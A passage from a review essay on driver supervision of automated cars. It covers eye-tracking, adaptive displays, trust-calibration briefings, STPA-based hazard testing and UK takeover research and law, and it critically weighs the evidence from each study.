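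The authors acknowledge that reading could also distract drivers just after an emergency handover. Seven looks in the minute after the handover, at the average length measured in uneventful driving, come to only about 1.3 seconds. It would matter more whether the driver was correcting the steering during those looks, and the averages do not show this.

All this research relies on the eye-mind assumption, that people are thinking about whatever their eyes rest on. The assumption is reasonable but has limits. In one of Geitner's experiments, drivers glanced at the screen of a navigation system even though it worked entirely by voice and displayed nothing. A driver can also look at a hazard scanner without working out what the hazard will do next, and a driver who has already learned what an icon means needs fewer looks to use it. Gaze is therefore indirect evidence of situation awareness. To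 measure understanding, the researchers could have paused the drive and asked what was behind the car, or staged a hazard that only an attentive driver would anticipate.

The results on trust and workload are ambiguous. *The interface challenge for semi-automated vehicles* reports that trust in the car rose significantly over the week among the first 17 participants, but did not correlate with looks at any particular item, so there is no direct evidence that people stopped checking the hazard scanner because they trusted the car more. In the pooled data, *The interface challenge for partially automated vehicles* reports that workload fell along with looks at information for monitoring the car. Drivers may have become more efficient, which a Level 2 designer would welcome, or they may have stopped monitoring, which would be a concern. A workload questionnaire cannot show which happened.

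In both papers, people who reported more lapses and errors in everyday driving tended to use the simpler items. This is a reason to test a display on forgetful drivers as well as careful ones.

### A display that changes with the driver

The authors propose an adaptive display that would change the prominence of each item automatically, rather than letting drivers choose their own layout. The interviews suggest that some drivers, given that choice, would remove the safety information they must use in a Level 2 car.

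Suppose someone commutes by the same route in such a car. On the first drive, the display might give most of its space to the hazard scanner, the map and the action explanation, with a small automation indicator in the corner. By the fifth drive, the map would have shrunk because the driver knows the way, and the indicator would have grown because commuters in the first experiment came to look at it more. The explanation would still be large. (This example is an extrapolation from the five-day experiment. The sketches in Ulahannan's report show a display that changes after handovers, not from day to day.)

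The hazard scanner is harder to place. If the display followed drivers' habits, the scanner would have almost disappeared by the fifth drive, and a driver who had stopped checking for hazards would get even less help in noticing them. Jennings and his co-authors recognise this and recommend keeping the scanner prominent while the car drives itself. In the 2020 paper, they also suggest presenting its information through another sense. For example, the car could make a sound when it detects a new hazard, though drivers might start to ignore the sounds if they were frequent.

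The recommendation to explain the car's actions is easier to adopt. Ulahannan compared Level 2 displays from Tesla, Cadillac and Audi in 2019 and found that none showed the driver why the car was acting as it was.

Nobody in these experiments used an adaptive display, and Ulahannan says the sketches "have not been validated experimentally". So there is no evidence yet that the display would improve supervision or takeovers, even if drivers liked it. Ulahannan proposes building a prototype and testing it in a partially automated car on a test track, measuring handover performance, workload and situation awareness. The results could depend on which measures are used, as Liang and colleagues found in other takeover research. A fair trial would also need a fixed display for comparison, and enough days of uneventful driving for people to stop paying attention before they have to take over.

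## Trust experiments, hazard analysis and what they mean for validation

A briefing before the drive can explain a car's limits more fully than a small display can. Khastgir, Birrell, Dhadyalla and Jennings used the simulated Level 4 car with a stop button to test whether such a briefing changes how much people trust an automated car.

### Telling people what the car cannot do

In the main experiment, Khastgir and colleagues gave each participant two ten-minute rides around a simulated Warwick campus. Each full ride had five hazards, such as a pedestrian who suddenly changed direction, a roundabout where the car accelerated instead of braking, and traffic lights that the car could not detect in fog or rain. The low-capability system could handle one of the five, and the high-capability system could handle four. For the rest, the participant had to press the button in time, and a crash ended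 the ride.

Of the 48 people who finished, 21 rode twice with the low-capability system and 12 rode twice with the high-capability one. Before the second ride, a researcher read them a script about their system's limits. One script explained that the supplier had saved money by fitting a single poor camera, and that such cameras struggle in rain, fog and glare. The team gave reasons as well as rules so that people could work out where else the car might fail. The other 15 people, the control group, tried both systems and heard nothing about what either could do.

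After each ride, participants rated two kinds of trust from 0 to 100%. "Trust in the system" meant believing that the system does what it is supposed to do. "Trust with the system" meant knowing its limits and being able to work around them.

| Average per ride | Low capability, before briefing | Low capability, after | High capability, before briefing | High capability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
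| Trust in the system | 32.4% | 65.4% | 54.2% | 70.5% |
| Trust with the system | 49.2% | 64.9% | 53.7% | 59.7% |
| Accidents | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Unnecessary stops | 0.48 | 2.67 | 2.41 | 1.67 |

The rise in trust in the system was highly significant, but the rise in trust with the system was not. Accidents and unnecessary stops changed significantly only in the low-capability group.

The team developed the idea of informed safety from these results. It means telling users what an automated system can and cannot do. Some of this information is static, such as a briefing or a manual, and some is dynamic, such as a display showing what the car is about to do. The experiment tested only the static part. Because few people read manuals, the team suggests virtual tours at the dealership, short videos or a voice assistant, but it had not yet evaluated any of these.

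The team also ran a smaller study with 15 participants, *Effect of Knowledge of Automation Capability on Trust and Workload* (2019). Trust rose again, but so did workload, especially with the low-capability system. A person who knows the car may fail in many ways has more to watch for. The team concluded that manufacturers should improve their systems as well as explain them.

### Calibrated trust, or just more of it?

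Khastgir and colleagues define calibration as adjusting trust to match an objective measure of trustworthiness. By that definition, the briefing seems to have made calibration worse. It reduced the gap in trust between the two systems from 22 points to five, although one system still failed at four of the five hazards and the other at only one. Khastgir and colleagues conclude that capability no longer affected trust once people knew the systems' limits. But the difference between the groups only just missed significance (p = 0.059), which in a sample of 33 people is weak evidence that there was no difference.

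A more favourable reading is possible because the team told participants that trust in the system means "it does what it says on the box". A poor system that is described accurately meets that definition, so someone could rate it highly and still be ready to stop the car. The low-capability group's behaviour partly fits this reading, since they crashed less and stopped the car more often. However, many of the extra stops were unnecessary, so people had become more cautious without becoming much better at telling when caution was needed.

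It is also unclear how much of the change came from the briefing. All 21 people in the low-capability group crashed on their first ride, so they gave their first trust rating just after a crash. On the second ride 13 of them did not crash, and their trust might have risen for that reason alone. Their first rides were also cut short, which left less time for unnecessary stops. By the second ride, everyone had met some of the hazards.

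The control group was meant to rule out an effect of experience, and its trust did not change between rides. But its members switched systems, so nobody rode with the same system twice without a briefing. They also rated the two systems similarly, which suggests that 15 people were too few to detect much. A better control group would have repeated the same ride after hearing something irrelevant.

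Most of the accidents happened because people pressed the button too late, rather than not at all. In a handover, a driver may know that the car performs poorly in fog but not realise that it is doing so now. Several participants complained that the car gave no warnings. Informed safety may therefore help prepare drivers for a takeover request, but it can't replace the request.

### Looking for hazards when nothing has broken

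Manufacturers can only disclose limits they have found. The doctoral thesis *Testing automated driving systems to calibrate drivers' trust* makes this connection explicitly, and uses STPA to choose tests that will expose a system's limits. The idea also drew on interviews with testing experts. In *The Science of Testing*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) concluded from these interviews that the industry needed hazard-based testing, which looks for ways a system may fail, alongside the usual checks that it meets its requirements.

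Nancy Leveson developed STPA for complex products that depend heavily on software. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) explains that such a product can be unsafe even if every component works as intended. STPA treats the driver as one of the controllers in the system. Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, which can be wrong. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) calls this picture a process model.

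In *Identifying Accident Causes of Driver-Vehicle Interactions Using System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2020), Chen, Khastgir, Jennings and colleagues applied the method to drivers. In one case, a safety driver supervising a prototype enters an area with a lower speed limit and does not brake because the driver wrongly believes the automation is on and will slow the car.

The same reasoning works for a handover. The following example is an illustration and does not come from their paper:

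1. Identify the loss and the hazard. The loss is death or injury. The hazard is a car travelling along a motorway with nobody steering.
2. Draw the control structure. The driver and the automation can both steer. A sensor detects the driver's hands on the wheel, and a dashboard light shows whether the automation is on.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. Analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to take an action, to omit it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. In this case, the automation stops steering too early and the driver does not start.
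4. Find the causes. The driver was reaching for a cup and rested a hand on the wheel. The sensor registered a takeover, so the automation released control, as designed. The light changed, but the driver was looking at the cup holder and still believes that the car is steering.

Nothing has broken, so a search for faulty parts would find no cause. The analysis leads to a safety requirement that the car keep steering until the driver has turned the wheel deliberately, then signal the release with a sound and a light. Researchers could test this in a simulator by asking people to reach for a drink with one hand on the wheel. They would check whether the car stayed in its lane, then pause the drive and ask the participants who had been steering. They would also need measurements of real drivers to decide how firm a movement must be to count as deliberate.

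*A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* criticises how STPA represents a driver, arguing that analysts usually place the human at the top of the control structure, as a supervisor. That may suit a factory, but in a car the driver and the automation can share the steering. A diagram of a handover therefore has to show both acting on the wheel, or the analyst may miss conflicts between them.

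### Turning a false belief into a test

*A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, a 2023 Warwick paper, describes how to turn hazards like these into tests. The accepted manuscript has a blank author list and gives Shufeng Chen as the contact. The framework paper builds on the 2020 paper, which it calls "our previous paper", but this is not enough to credit Jennings with the framework.

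The engineers first use STPA to identify an unsafe action, the belief behind it and the reason for that belief. They then build a scenario from the road, the weather, the moving traffic and the circumstances that make the action unsafe. They add a "stimulating point", a deliberate fault that might create the false belief, and set criteria for passing. Finally, they write the scenario in a standard language that both people and simulators can use, which the researchers extended to describe events inside the car.

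The paper's main example is a driver who does not brake. The car is travelling at 50 mph, 50 metres before a 30 mph sign, with its automation off. The testers inject code that wrongly lights the "automation on" indicator. To pass, the driver must not believe the indicator, that the automation is on, or that it will slow the car. The testers keep other cars from following closely, because a driver might avoid braking for fear of being hit from behind.

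Testers cannot observe a driver's belief directly. They can see whether the driver brakes, but at 50 mph the car reaches the sign in just over two seconds, so a driver who reacts slowly may look the same as one who is deceived. To tell them apart, testers would have to question the driver afterwards or allow more time. It also seems unreasonable to expect a driver to disbelieve a lit indicator. If drivers fail this test, the better remedy is probably an indicator that cannot light by mistake.

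Applying the framework to a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver produced 635 scenarios. Of these, 276 concerned the brake pedal, 124 the steering wheel, 85 the accelerator, 77 the parking brake and 73 switching the automation on or off. The paper does not report how many the drivers passed. Safety drivers are also paid to watch the road, so even good results would be weak evidence of how a Level 3 customer who had been reading would respond.

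The authors call these scenarios the "smart miles" among the 11 billion miles that automated cars would have to drive to prove that they are 20% safer than humans. The 11 billion figure comes from a RAND study cited by the University of Warwick. Testing these scenarios is a better use of time than driving on a clear, straight road. But they show how an accident could happen, not how often it will, and a safety case needs both. In *A human reliability analysis method based on STPA-IDAC and BN-SLIM*, Liao, Qiao and colleagues addressed the question of how often for Level 3 takeovers by combining STPA with a statistical model.

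### What driver evidence adds to validation

Car engineers traditionally rate a malfunction by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control the car. In this model, the driver is integral to controlling the vehicle, so the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020) examines how the model is affected by automation. The problem is clearest at Level 3, where the driver may be watching a film when the malfunction occurs.

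Suppose a manufacturer argues that its car is safe because it detects a failed sensor, issues a takeover request within half a second and keeps steering for another ten seconds, by which time the driver will have taken over. Engineers can verify the first three claims without a driver, but the fourth is about how people behave. If it is false, the car can meet its whole technical specification and still crash. To support it, the manufacturer needs evidence from people like its customers, including those who are slow to take over, doing what its customers will do. The argument also needs to cover how people drive after taking over.

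### The ten-second rule

According to the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), the 2021 United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems give the driver at least ten seconds to resume control after a takeover request. These systems drive a car on motorways without the driver watching, at up to 37 mph in that version of the rules. If the driver does not take over, the car brings itself to a safe stop. The car must also pause any film or game on its own screens when it makes the request.

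The ten seconds therefore cover takeover time but not stabilisation time, which was up to 22 seconds for lane position in the experiment by Melnicuk, Jennings and others. The University of Warwick says that WMG's research on automated vehicles contributed to 13 national and international standards, but it does not mention the ten-second rule in that account.

The Department for Transport commissioned its study to find out what people can safely do while such a car drives itself. The research agency Lacuna ran it with University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. They recruited 97 people and analysed data from 87, of whom 63 drove at UCL and 24 at Loughborough. Each person did eight drives with two to four minutes of automation. A takeover request followed, either because of roadworks, when the driver should slow down, or because congestion had cleared, when the driver should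 speed up.

The researchers asked participants to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. Participants had up to 30 seconds to respond and did not know about the ten-second rule. After taking over, they drove for 30 seconds. The researchers also recorded whether participants had completely stopped the activity and put away anything they were using for it.

| Activity | Mean takeover time, Loughborough | Mean takeover time, UCL | Fully put away, Loughborough | Fully put away, UCL |
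|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game on a handheld phone | 5.25 s | 4.58 s | 82.6% | 12.1% |
| Film on a mounted phone | 4.57 s | 4.28 s | 43.5% | 15.5% |
| Word search or sudoku | 4.67 s | 4.43 s | 83.3% | 79.7% |
| Magazine | 4.50 s | 4.33 s | 95.7% | 90.3% |
| Pretend popcorn (cotton balls) | 4.59 s | 4.02 s | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Drinking water | 3.87 s | 3.11 s | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| Nothing | 3.24–3.58 s | 3.08–3.12 s | – | – |

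The average takeover times are well within ten seconds, but some people took longer, and the slowest needed 24.4 seconds after reading a magazine. According to the study's summary, magazines led to quicker takeovers, but neither the averages nor the slowest time supports this.

More worryingly, people took over without being ready to drive. At UCL, most phone users began driving with the game or film still running. Over the takeover and the next 30 seconds, people at both sites looked at the rear-view and right-hand mirrors for only about 0.6 seconds in total. This may be partly because they did not have to change lane, but drivers about to brake for roadworks ought to know what is behind them. Most of these handovers would count as successes under a rule based only on takeover time.

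At UCL, people took control by moving the wheel or a pedal, while at Loughborough they had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher handed over control. Far more people at Loughborough put the handheld phone away first. This difference may be useful to designers, because having to declare themselves ready may have prompted people to finish what they were doing. However, the simulators and samples also differed, and only a direct comparison could confirm this explanation.

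The study gives less clear evidence about driving after the takeover. No activity significantly affected how often people strayed from their lane. At UCL, people strayed in about half of the drives even after doing nothing, and some complained about how the steering felt. UCL drivers also took an average of 18.9 seconds to slow for the roadworks after doing nothing, longer than after most of the activities, so distraction can't explain their slow response. The study excluded people who needed glasses, and the automation lasted only a few minutes, much less than many motorway journeys.

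### UK law on handover

British policy uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who sits at the controls while the car drives itself. That person is not legally the driver and does not have to watch the road, but must be fit and qualified to drive. After a takeover request, the user-in-charge becomes the driver again and takes on full responsibility. This legal change is immediate, but the person's steering and situation awareness may take much longer to recover.

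The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides the legal framework but leaves much of the detail to secondary legislation. In June 2025 the government said it expected to implement the full Act from the second half of 2027. In PAVE's *WMG Professor shares expertise on Automated Vehicles with MPs*, Khastgir criticises the Act's safety ambition, that automated cars should match a "careful and competent human driver", for lacking technical detail. That detail would have to include what a driver must do before the car may release control, since a hand on the wheel and a spoken "Ready to drive" are very different tests of readiness.
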